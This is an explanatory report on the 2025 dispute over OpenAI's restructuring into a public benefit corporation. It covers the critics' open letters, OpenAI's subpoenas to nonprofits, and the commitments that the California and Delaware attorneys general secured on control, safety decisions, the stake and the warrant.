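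Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said the organisers were trying to take OpenAI's leaders at their word, and "now it's time for them to show the receipts". A public answer would have been hard to take back, and an attorney general could have held OpenAI to it. But OpenAI had no obligation to reply, and the signatories could only embarrass the company. Unlike Bonta, they could not order witnesses to testify under oath.

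Encode also pointed to some urgency, noting that OpenAI was about to release GPT-5 and citing reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating Microsoft's rights to AGI.

More than 100 people and organisations were on the first list, nearly three times as many as in April. They included dozens of nonprofits and more than 50 professors. The article *OpenAI sparks trust crisis* identifies the four Nobel laureates as Hinton, Hart and the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Sheldon Glashow. It also names the nine former members of OpenAI's team, seven of whom had signed the April letter. The other two were Rosie Campbell, who had joined the former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit, and Helen Toner, who had served on the nonprofit's board and took part in dismissing Altman in 2023. Toner had not been an employee, so only eight of the nine were former employees.

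The signatories also included celebrities such as the British actor Stephen Fry and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Al-Sibai seemed puzzled by Fry's presence, but the letter made no technical claim that needed an expert's backing, and an actor is as much a beneficiary of the mission as a law professor. The organisers later opened the letter to a much wider public. It had more than 10,000 signatures by October, Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* for The Verge.

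### The seven questions

The questions follow the April letter's six safeguards closely and add a request for a document.

The signatories first asked whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of profit. O'Leary and Savitt had in effect said that Delaware's default rule would not impose one. OpenAI could still add the duty to the PBC's certificate, and answering with a clear yes would have committed it to doing so. Answering no would have confirmed the objection in the 12 May letter.

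They then asked about the nonprofit's control. The public already knew that the nonprofit could appoint and remove directors, but a full answer would have shown whether it could also order actions, such as halting a release, without first replacing the board.

An answer to the question about directors' financial interests would have shown whether the people approving the restructuring stood to gain from it. Under *Oberly*, that answer could decide which side had to prove its case in court. In May, O'Leary and Savitt had named eight independent directors and described their careers, but not their investments. Some of the directors held senior jobs at technology or investment companies, so a complete answer would have needed to cover indirect interests as well as any shares in OpenAI.

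On profit caps, the signatories asked whether OpenAI would "abide by its commitment to devote excess profits to the benefit of humanity". OpenAI had already announced that shares in the PBC would have no cap, but it had not explained how it would treat investors who had accepted a cap years earlier. *OpenAI sparks trust crisis* raises the possibility that OpenAI would lift their caps retroactively. Because those investors had put in their money on capped terms, lifting the caps would be a gift from the public unless the nonprofit received something of equal value.

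The organisers therefore also wanted OpenAI's estimates of the profits above the caps. If, in a hypothetical case, OpenAI forecast a 5% chance of earning $4 trillion above the caps and a 95% chance of never reaching them, the nonprofit's right to those profits would be worth about $200 billion, before any discount for the years of waiting. That is two-thirds of the company's valuation that April, even though the right would most likely pay nothing. With the real estimates, outsiders could have judged whether the nonprofit's new stake was a fair exchange. Such forecasts are guesses, and OpenAI had an interest in keeping them low if they would set the price, but publishing them would at least have let others challenge the assumptions.

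One of the seven questions was whether OpenAI would sell AGI commercially. OpenAI had promised that AGI would belong to the nonprofit, and Encode called handing control of it to for-profit actors "a betrayal of OpenAI's charitable mission". To answer, OpenAI would have had to say who would decide how people could use AGI, who would collect the proceeds, and who would decide whether a system is AGI. The last point matters because a company that may sell only systems short of AGI has a strong incentive never to acknowledge that it has built AGI.

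The signatories also wanted OpenAI to recommit to its Charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI could easily have agreed, because it alone would judge when that commitment applied, so a refusal to answer is more informative than a yes would have been. A serious recommitment would also have had to bind investors. The 2019 investors had signed agreements that the Charter came first, but buyers of ordinary shares would sign such agreements only if OpenAI required it.

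The last request was to release the capped-profit company's operating agreement, which the public knew mainly from the sentences OpenAI had chosen to quote. With the full text, anyone could have compared the old and new terms clause by clause. OpenAI might reasonably have redacted some investors' terms, but secrecy about the clauses on the mission and control would have been harder to justify, because OpenAI had cited them for years as a reason to trust it.

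From its founding, OpenAI said in its tax filings that any member of the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When reporters asked for them, OpenAI supplied only a narrow financial statement, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's practice since 2022 had been not to distribute further internal documents, in line with "industry standards". Although this policy is normal for a technology company, it is awkward for a charity meant to benefit everyone.

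### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not at first reply publicly to the letter. In September, The Verge's podcast Decoder devoted an episode, *The quest to keep OpenAI honest*, to the restructuring. OpenAI declined to comment and referred the programme to Altman's May post, in which he predicted the "largest and most effective nonprofit in history". OpenAI had answered the April letter in much the same way.

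That month OpenAI also published a statement on the nonprofit and the PBC. It said that it was still working with both attorneys general and that the nonprofit had opened applications for the first wave of a $50 million grant programme. The grants were for public understanding of AI, community projects and economic opportunity. The full programme was about nineteen times what the nonprofit had given away in 2023, and OpenAI said the restructuring would "unlock the ability to do much more". OpenAI's fullest account of the nonprofit's powers over the PBC was still its May letter to Bonta, which the public had seen only because Aguilar passed it to a journalist.

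### The subpoenas

On 19 August, fifteen days after the open letter appeared, a man came to Johnston's home with legal papers from OpenAI, Field reported. OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its court battle with Musk. The nonprofits told NBC News, in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), that the demands were far too broad and looked like intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. He said Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to uncover any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. His explanation fits Encode, which had filed a brief for Musk, better than it fits groups that had filed nothing. OpenAI asked Encode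 for its communications with Musk and with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

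## The attorneys general's review and the terms of October 2025

While OpenAI's critics campaigned in public, Bonta and Jennings dealt with the company almost entirely in private. Either could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, but on 27 and 28 October 2025 they agreed not to object in return for about twenty commitments on who would control the PBC and how it would make safety decisions.

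### How the reviews began

Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI might become a for-profit company. In a letter to OpenAI's lawyers that month, she asked to see the terms of any such deal before it closed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). The timing mattered because a court can stop a restructuring far more easily than undo one after investors have received their shares.

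The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) quotes Jennings's spokesman, Mat Marshall, as saying that state intervention in a corporation's charter "does not happen often" and usually involves nonprofit hospitals. Jennings hired lawyers from the New York firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from the investment bank Moelis & Company to support Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks with OpenAI.

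Jennings also disclosed her review in an amicus brief in Musk's federal lawsuit, as Law360 reported in *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). The Inquirer later wrote that both attorneys general had filed court papers "challenging" OpenAI's plan. That word seems too strong, since Law360 reported only that Delaware had disclosed an investigation, and Bonta declined to join Musk's case.

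The start of California's investigation is less clear. In October 2025 Bonta said his office had been investigating "over the last year and a half" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Taken literally, that means it began in about April 2024, months before the press reported any plan to restructure. Public Citizen had been asking Bonta to investigate since January 2024. In June its co-president wrote again, addressing the letter to both Bonta and a deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin (Weissman, *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General*, 2024), so Lamerdin was probably already handling the matter.

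By early November 2024, OpenAI was in preliminary talks with Bonta's office. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024) reported that regulators were likely to examine how the company valued its intellectual property, including ChatGPT. On 6 December, Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI to ask how it would move assets out of the nonprofit, what they were worth and what the restructuring would involve. He reminded OpenAI that its articles of incorporation irrevocably dedicated those assets to its charitable purpose, and asked for an answer by 8 January.

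Bonta's office would not tell reporters whether OpenAI had met that deadline. A spokesperson said the office could not comment on "an ongoing investigation", according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). By April, the office would no longer confirm that an investigation existed.

### No public reply to the letters

Both reviews were already months old when *Not for Private Gain* reached the two offices. The Associated Press story in Newsday that week carried only a statement Jennings had made the previous autumn, that she would review any transaction to ensure that "the public's interests are adequately protected".

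Neither attorney general is known to have replied publicly to the letters of 17 April and 12 May or to have met their authors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025) thanks Bonta, Jennings and their staff but mentions no reply or meeting. The two offices may have spoken to the letters' authors privately.

OpenAI had much better access. Its lawyers' letter to Bonta of 15 May refers to matters "we've discussed in detail with your office" (OpenAI, 2025). An investigator naturally talks more to the organisation it is investigating than to its critics, but this meant that Hedley and his co-authors had to guess at terms OpenAI was already discussing with the officials they were writing to.

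When Jennings explained OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025, she credited "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice did not mention any of the letters in its announcement of the October deal.

### The warning of 5 September 2025

Concerns about child safety, rather than the restructuring, led the two officials to end their silence about OpenAI's conduct. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned OpenAI and other technology companies about chatbots that held sexual or manipulative conversations with children. The following week, Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware, and on 5 September they sent a joint letter to the nonprofit's board.

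The two attorneys general wrote that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers. They cited a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents had sued OpenAI in August. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

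Bonta and Jennings connected these deaths to the restructuring. They reminded the board that its plan "is subject to review" and wrote that OpenAI had to make sure it did no harm before it could benefit humanity, according to *Too Much Chatter?*, a law firm's summary of the letter (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025). They added that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to release AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this.

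This was a broad reading of OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The April letter had concentrated on what would happen when OpenAI built AGI. A court might not agree that the mission covers how a present-day chatbot talks to teenagers, but OpenAI had little reason to argue the point while it needed both attorneys general to let its plan go ahead.

Later in September, Bonta met Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, and told Bloomberg News that Altman seemed "authentically committed" to fixing the problems. He also noted that the restructuring gave OpenAI another reason to act, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). By then, OpenAI had announced parental controls and was developing software to estimate users' ages, but Bonta wanted the company to verify ages.

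On 27 October, the day California signed its agreement, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, thought such measures had helped persuade the officials, along with the private negotiations. The agreement has one sentence on young users, in which OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The promise sets no standard for those measures and does not require age checks, so an attorney general would find it hard to prove a breach.

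### What the two documents allow the officials to do

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final plan on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on 27 October. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the same day. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the two documents "the restructuring agreements".

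A statement of no objection is an official's written notice that they will not challenge a transaction. It is weaker than an approval because the official does not declare the transaction lawful or desirable. Jennings gave hers on the condition that OpenAI make several commitments. If OpenAI breaks one, Jennings can go to court, as she could have before the deal.

A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between two parties. Many are not legally binding, but California's reads much like a contract. The version published by the California Attorney General (2025) took effect when signed and can end only if both parties consent in writing. Both accept that the San Francisco Superior Court will decide any dispute. Bonta can therefore sue OpenAI for breaking a specific promise, such as a promise to publish a report, without first proving that its directors betrayed the charity's purpose.

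Bonta agreed not to object on the understanding that OpenAI had told him the truth and left out nothing important. He also relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially "fair or reasonable" for the nonprofit, which would hold about 26% of the PBC, and stated no finding of his own. If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that his promise no longer holds. In the final paragraph he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

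The deal was less final than some reports made it sound. In a typical settlement, the government gives up its claims, but Bonta promised only not to object to this transaction, based on the facts he had. Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters story from April, had said that Bonta's office needed to approve the restructuring, and CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described OpenAI as "settling an investigation".

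The memorandum has two enforcement weaknesses. It sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. Many of its promises also concern the PBC, but only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to it. If the PBC failed to publish its annual report, Bonta's most direct claim would be against the nonprofit, for not making the company publish it.

### Class N stock and the two boards

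The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, called Class N stock. The holder alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval before it can:

- change its corporate governance guidelines, or the article of its certificate that states the mission
- agree to a merger or sale of the company, or sell a material part of its assets
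- issue more Class N stock
- create most other kinds of shares that can vote on directors
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

This list protects the nonprofit from dilution, the risk Michael Dorff had raised in May. It does not cover budgets, the choice of chief executive or product launches.

The nonprofit's power to remove directors is also less exclusive than it first appeared. Obsolete reported that the nonprofit would have "sole authority" to appoint and remove them, but the memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointments. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this power against a director they considered too cautious, but the nonprofit's 26% of the shares would make it hard for them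 to reach two-thirds, and the nonprofit could appoint a replacement with similar views.

All these powers last only as long as the nonprofit holds the Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up. The memorandum requires advance notice of any change to the PBC's certificate that reduces Class N rights, but it does not explicitly mention a simple surrender of the shares. Bonta could argue that a surrender is a change of control, which requires notice.

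A more immediate problem was that the two boards had almost the same members. In October 2025, eight of the nonprofit's nine directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. If the nonprofit's board wanted to dismiss the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, eight of its nine members would be voting on whether to remove themselves.

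The officials required one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, by 28 October 2026. On a board of nine, seven directors would still also sit on the PBC's board. These directors must attend annual training on their separate duties to the nonprofit and the PBC. The PBC's chief compliance officer, an employee of the company the nonprofit oversees, provides the training together with outside lawyers.

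OpenAI also agreed that most of the PBC's directors would be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides who meets this test, and only directors who do may sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. Obsolete pointed out that three directors whom OpenAI counted as independent (Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo) ran businesses that were customers of OpenAI or could benefit from its work. If a stricter test excluded these three as well as Altman, only four of the eight directors would be independent, one short of a majority.

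### Safety decisions and the Charter

The most important term requires the PBC's directors, on "safety and security issues", to consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so investors bought their shares subject to it.

The rule sets aside the balancing that Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires, a legal difficulty the May letter did not address. The memorandum relies on another provision of Delaware law, Section 141(a), which lets a company's certificate of incorporation change the default that the board manages the business. Jennings accepted the clause, but a shareholder who lost money because of a delayed release could still challenge its validity in court.

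The rule applies to everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does and to the PBC board's own decisions on safety and security. Neither official defined the phrase further. Whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon is clearly a safety issue. It is much less clear whether the phrase covers lobbying against a safety law or cutting a research team's budget, and the directors might decide that the ordinary balancing duty applies to those decisions.

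The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can demand changes or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit and the PBC must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Under the plan of May 2025, the nonprofit might have had to replace the PBC's directors to stop a release, but the SSC's approval right lets the nonprofit stop one directly.

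Outsiders could not tell how far that right extended. The memorandum bases it on OpenAI's practice before the restructuring and on a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published. Bonta was to receive the new contract, but OpenAI did not have to make it public.

The SSC's chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the PBC's board. Kolter, who kept the position, may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the same safety and security information as the PBC's directors. The other members of the SSC may sit on both boards, and the memorandum does not give the chair a veto, so they could outvote him.

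OpenAI also agreed that the PBC would publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that this was "one of the key concessions". The Charter contains the stop-and-assist commitment, so the PBC adopted that as well. But the Charter is not in the PBC's certificate, and the 21-day notice requirement does not cover changes to it. If OpenAI refused to help a rival close to AGI, an attorney general would have to argue that the company had stopped using the principles it had promised to use.

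### What OpenAI has to report

OpenAI must regularly tell the public and the officials what it is doing. The timetable below follows California's memorandum.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the PBC's progress toward the mission | The public | At least once a year |
| Meeting with the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee | Attorney general | Twice a year |
| Meeting with senior PBC staff | Attorney general | Every quarter, or more often if needed |
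| Contract on the SSC's approval right, and any material amendment | Attorney general | Promptly |
| Material change to the SSC's authority | Attorney general | In advance, with no fixed period |
| Change of control, change to the PBC's mission, or reduction of Class N rights | Attorney general | At least 21 days before the nonprofit consents |

The annual report goes further than the report to shareholders that Delaware law requires every two years. It must "demonstrate" progress, which encourages OpenAI to describe its successes, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to discuss failures or disputed releases.

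An attorney general can use the 21 days to examine a major change and, if necessary, ask a court to stop it. Neither the notice nor the waiting period gives the official a veto. OpenAI must supply every material fact, and the 21 days do not begin if the notice leaves out required information, because it does not count as filed. Bonta may hire outside experts to study the change, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs.

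### Following one disputed release

In the earlier example, a model could help people make a biological weapon, and OpenAI's safety staff ask for a three-month delay that would cost $2 billion.

The staff's warning first has to reach the SSC, but the memorandum does not give employees a direct route to the committee or require managers to pass on every objection. Kolter will learn of the problem if someone tells the PBC's board, because he receives the safety information its directors receive, but he may hear nothing if managers settle the matter among themselves. OpenAI's board has gone uninformed before. Helen Toner, a former director, said that the nonprofit's board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Weissman quoted both statements in his letter to Bonta.

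If the warning does get through, the SSC's members are not allowed to take the $2 billion into account as a loss to investors. They can order the delay even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. If the PBC released the model anyway, it would break its contract with the nonprofit, which could sue it and dismiss its directors. If the nonprofit did nothing, Bonta or Jennings could sue it for failing to protect the mission, and Bonta could also rely on the promises in the memorandum.

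The harder case is an SSC that lets the release go ahead. As under the old structure, its members could lawfully do so to keep a more reckless competitor from taking the lead. But if they used the competitor as an excuse to protect the company's revenue, they would breach their fiduciary duty as directors of the nonprofit, and either attorney general could sue them. According to Obsolete, Todor Markov, one of the former employees who had tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, saw this duty as a partial answer to the overlap between the boards.

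To win, the attorney general would need evidence of the SSC members' real reasons for approving a release. The memorandum does not require the SSC to record those reasons, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a charity's directors. Clear proof might come from a whistleblower or testimony under oath.

An official might also learn of the dispute too late. OpenAI does not have to notify either state before releasing a model. If no one came forward, Bonta might first hear of the objection at the next quarterly meeting, up to three months after the release, and then only if he asked the right question or OpenAI raised it. A court could then order better safeguards or remove a director, but it could not undo any help the model had already given to someone dangerous.

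### Where California and Delaware differ

The two documents match almost paragraph for paragraph on control, safety and reporting, judging by the paired citations in Not For Private Gain's statement. The main difference in substance is that in California's memorandum, the nonprofit and the PBC also agree to keep their headquarters in the state and to give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a move. Six of the memorandum's nine introductory clauses deal with OpenAI's ties to California, such as the jobs and tax revenue it brings.

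The promise to stay is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties, so the company could leave if its directors had a good reason. The memorandum also states that the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California that "benefit the People of California", which supports Bonta's claim to supervise them. Delaware's statement seems to have no equivalent of either paragraph.

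California's and Delaware's terms may also differ on the second nonprofit-only director. California requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which most naturally means that someone already on the board would give up their PBC seat. Jennings announced only that the nonprofit will have two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, which OpenAI could achieve by appointing someone new.

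### Why the officials accepted a deal

Jennings said that throughout her review she wanted the public safety mission to come ahead of the PBC's financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the restructuring to treat the nonprofit fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. The last aim led to a term that had received little attention in the letters. The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could use this right to test a model itself.

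She described "a long and intensive negotiation" and argued that the result would let OpenAI remain a "global innovator" while strengthening the safeguards on its technology. Bonta similarly said his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI puts safety first, as well as "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California".

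Neither official explained in these announcements why the new structure would serve the mission better than the old one. Lovely wrote that legal experts had repeatedly told him the law required OpenAI to prove that it would. He thought the outcome was political, since both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI had become one of the most powerful organisations in the world. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the restructuring failed. Altman wrote on the day of the deal that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued". The space given to jobs and headquarters in the memorandum suggests that Bonta was thinking about a possible move, whoever raised it. Bonta also had a legal reason to care whether OpenAI left, because his authority over the nonprofit depends on its doing business or holding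 assets in the state.

But the deal also has a good legal explanation. Bonta and Jennings could have sued OpenAI and lost, as Delaware's attorney general did in *Oberly*, or won an order that merely preserved a structure that had failed to restrain the company in 2023. By negotiating, they obtained terms that a judge would have been unlikely to design, including quarterly meetings and a safety committee with a chair from outside the PBC's board. In return, they gave up their best opportunity to block the restructuring, when OpenAI most needed their cooperation.

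Both officials said they would enforce the terms. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" when the public interest required it. The memorandum has no expiry date, so Bonta's successors will take over enforcing it in California.

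## November 2025: what the authors gained, what they lost and how much the letters mattered

In the first days of November 2025, Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin, four of the five people who had written to Bonta and Jennings in May, published Not For Private Gain's statement on the deal. They concluded that OpenAI's restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission" but was "a substantial improvement upon the original proposal". Whitmer went through the terms with Rob Wiblin on 4 November in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, and was sometimes harsher than the group's statement.

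### What became of each demand

The table compares OpenAI's first plan for the April letter's six safeguards with the outcome, and adds the nonprofit's financial stake.

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Leaders have a duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce | No | Yes, over the powers the nonprofit kept |
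| Investors' profits have a cap | Reportedly not | No |
| Most directors are independent | No requirement | Yes, though the PBC's board decides who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not by default | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Not by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | About $130 billion, or 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

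In May the authors' most important demand was an enforceable duty to the mission, and they won it only for safety and security. On most other matters the PBC's directors may weigh profit against the mission, and if the nonprofit disagrees with them, its main recourse is to replace them. The authors called this a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's old power to manage the business.

They particularly regretted that the mission-first rule did not explicitly cover lobbying. In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that September, Robert Weissman had pointed out that Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AI regulation was essential, but that by early 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI laws, including any that California or Delaware might pass. Under the new terms, the PBC's directors could probably treat such lobbying as an ordinary business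 matter.

The two attorneys general lost their legal authority over the business when the nonprofit lost its own. The authors still thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely than before, because they now had specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they could ask questions. Whitmer also thought shareholders would find it easier to sue over safety. The PBC's certificate now gives them a clear rule to cite, although the 2% stake they would need to sue was worth $10 billion that October.

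The Charter and the independent majority survived largely intact. The authors valued the Charter partly because it preserves the original meaning of the mission. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI had described its mission in terms of building tools that help people solve hard problems, a description that would fit almost any AI company. By contrast, the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment may require OpenAI to stop competing. But the authors thought this commitment would bind the company legally only if it were in the PBC's certificate, and it is not.

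### The loss of AGI

The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence had previously excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Microsoft's new agreement with OpenAI gives it access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. An independent expert panel must also confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it has built AGI.

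The authors called this "a poignant loss", although they recognised that nonprofit ownership of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of going public. Whitmer wondered how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefits humanity while licensing it to a company it does not control. The SSC can still stop OpenAI from releasing an AGI it considers dangerous, but it has no similar power to decide who profits from a safe one.

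Whitmer and Wiblin agreed that the size of the loss depends on how AGI arrives. If AGI quickly transforms the economy and gives its owner enormous power, the nonprofit has lost the right to intervene at the moment OpenAI's founders created it for. If AGI spreads gradually, as one product among many, people may get much of the benefit by using it, and the nonprofit would have less reason to take it over. Whitmer thought the first possibility was likely enough that the loss "stings".

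### The stake and the warrant

The nonprofit's 26% of the PBC was worth about $130 billion at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. Microsoft had 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. In January 2025 the Financial Times had reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation at the time, or 9% of the valuation it was then negotiating with investors. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value, since a stake of 9–19% would have been worth $45–95 billion by October.

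The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The warrant pays out only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold over 15 years. If the number of shares stays the same, OpenAI would have to be worth $5 trillion. Obsolete pointed out that no company had ever reached that value when the deal closed. If OpenAI issued a quarter more shares, it would have to be worth $6.25 trillion.

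The share price would need to grow by about 17% a year until 2040. That is fast for such a large company, but OpenAI's valuation had risen almost sixfold from $86 billion in the previous two years. Wiblin thought a tenfold rise "very plausible" even to someone who does not expect much from AGI.

If the nonprofit had kept all its existing shares, they would be worth $1.3 trillion at ten times the original price. OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" from the warrant but did not announce how much. Obsolete cited a report in The Information that the nonprofit could receive further shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a $5 trillion valuation.

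Even so, the profit caps could have been worth far more to the nonprofit. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the investors' caps totaled about $272 billion. By that estimate, if OpenAI eventually paid its owners $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $4.7 trillion under the caps. A 26% share would be better for the nonprofit only if the total payout stayed below about $370 billion. Mowshowitz thought Levine's estimate too low, and OpenAI had raised more money since, so the break-even point was probably higher. He put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, and possibly more than $500 billion.

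Hedley and his co-authors gave no figure of their own, because OpenAI had published neither the warrant's terms nor the current caps. They wrote that they would be pleased if the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had given up, but thought this unlikely. Whitmer told Wiblin that the warrant could be anything from a good substitute for the caps to a "total fig leaf". He was somewhat reassured that Jennings had hired financial advisers, which made an embarrassingly small warrant less likely.

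The authors also worried that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. Suppose that in 2040, shortly before the deadline, the share price is 9.8 times its original level and launching a new model would push it above ten times. Safety staff ask the SSC for a three-month delay, which would take the launch past the deadline. If the SSC agrees, the nonprofit could lose hundreds of billions of dollars that it might have spent on curing diseases.

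Legally, the SSC's members should ignore that money, because they are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests and the nonprofit is a shareholder. But they might easily persuade themselves that the launch was safe enough. Ordinary shares also reward growth, but they have no threshold at which a small rise in price is suddenly worth so much. OpenAI's announcement refers to a tenfold increase "after 15 years", which could mean that only the final price counts. In that case, the warrant would create less pressure to hurry in the early years.

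### Weak points in the nonprofit's control

The authors wrote that if the directors who sat on both boards were loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss them would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission and would mainly strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that the arrangement had "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

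Whitmer noted that overlapping boards are common in groups of companies, and that conscientious directors who sat on both boards could act faster. But he expected even well-meaning directors to struggle with two conflicting duties. He would have preferred the boards to share about two directors and otherwise have different members, roughly the reverse of what the attorneys general required.

He worried less about the shareholders' power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote. If the nonprofit votes its 26% to keep a director, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining shares, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. The nonprofit's protection would weaken if it sold shares to pay for its grants. Selling $25 billion worth at the October price would reduce its stake to 21%, and about 84% of the remaining shares would then be enough to remove a director.

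The SSC's undefined powers are a more serious problem. Whitmer thought the committee could argue that it decides what counts as a safety and security issue, which would give it very broad authority. The Midas Project, which had helped organise the August letter, feared that the committee's authority would be too narrow. In a passage that Mowshowitz reprinted, it warned that OpenAI might classify decisions about pricing, partnerships, release dates and computing power as ordinary business. The unpublished board resolution of September 2024 might settle some of this, and the authors asked OpenAI to release it.

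The SSC had four members: Zico Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general with experience in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Whitmer said it was "not crazy" to consider this quite a good team. But all four were part-time directors, and OpenAI had announced no staff for them. The authors thought the committee could not oversee a company of thousands of people without full-time staff, and they listed such staff among five signs of progress they would look for over the next year.

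### Disagreement over the deal

Whitmer considered the deal clearly better than the December 2024 plan and arguably better than how OpenAI had operated before that plan, but "just a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI should have been. He said OpenAI might have opened with an extreme proposal so that critics would count any retreat as a victory, though he did not claim to know this. Mowshowitz similarly compared OpenAI to a mugger who demands all of someone's money and settles for half.

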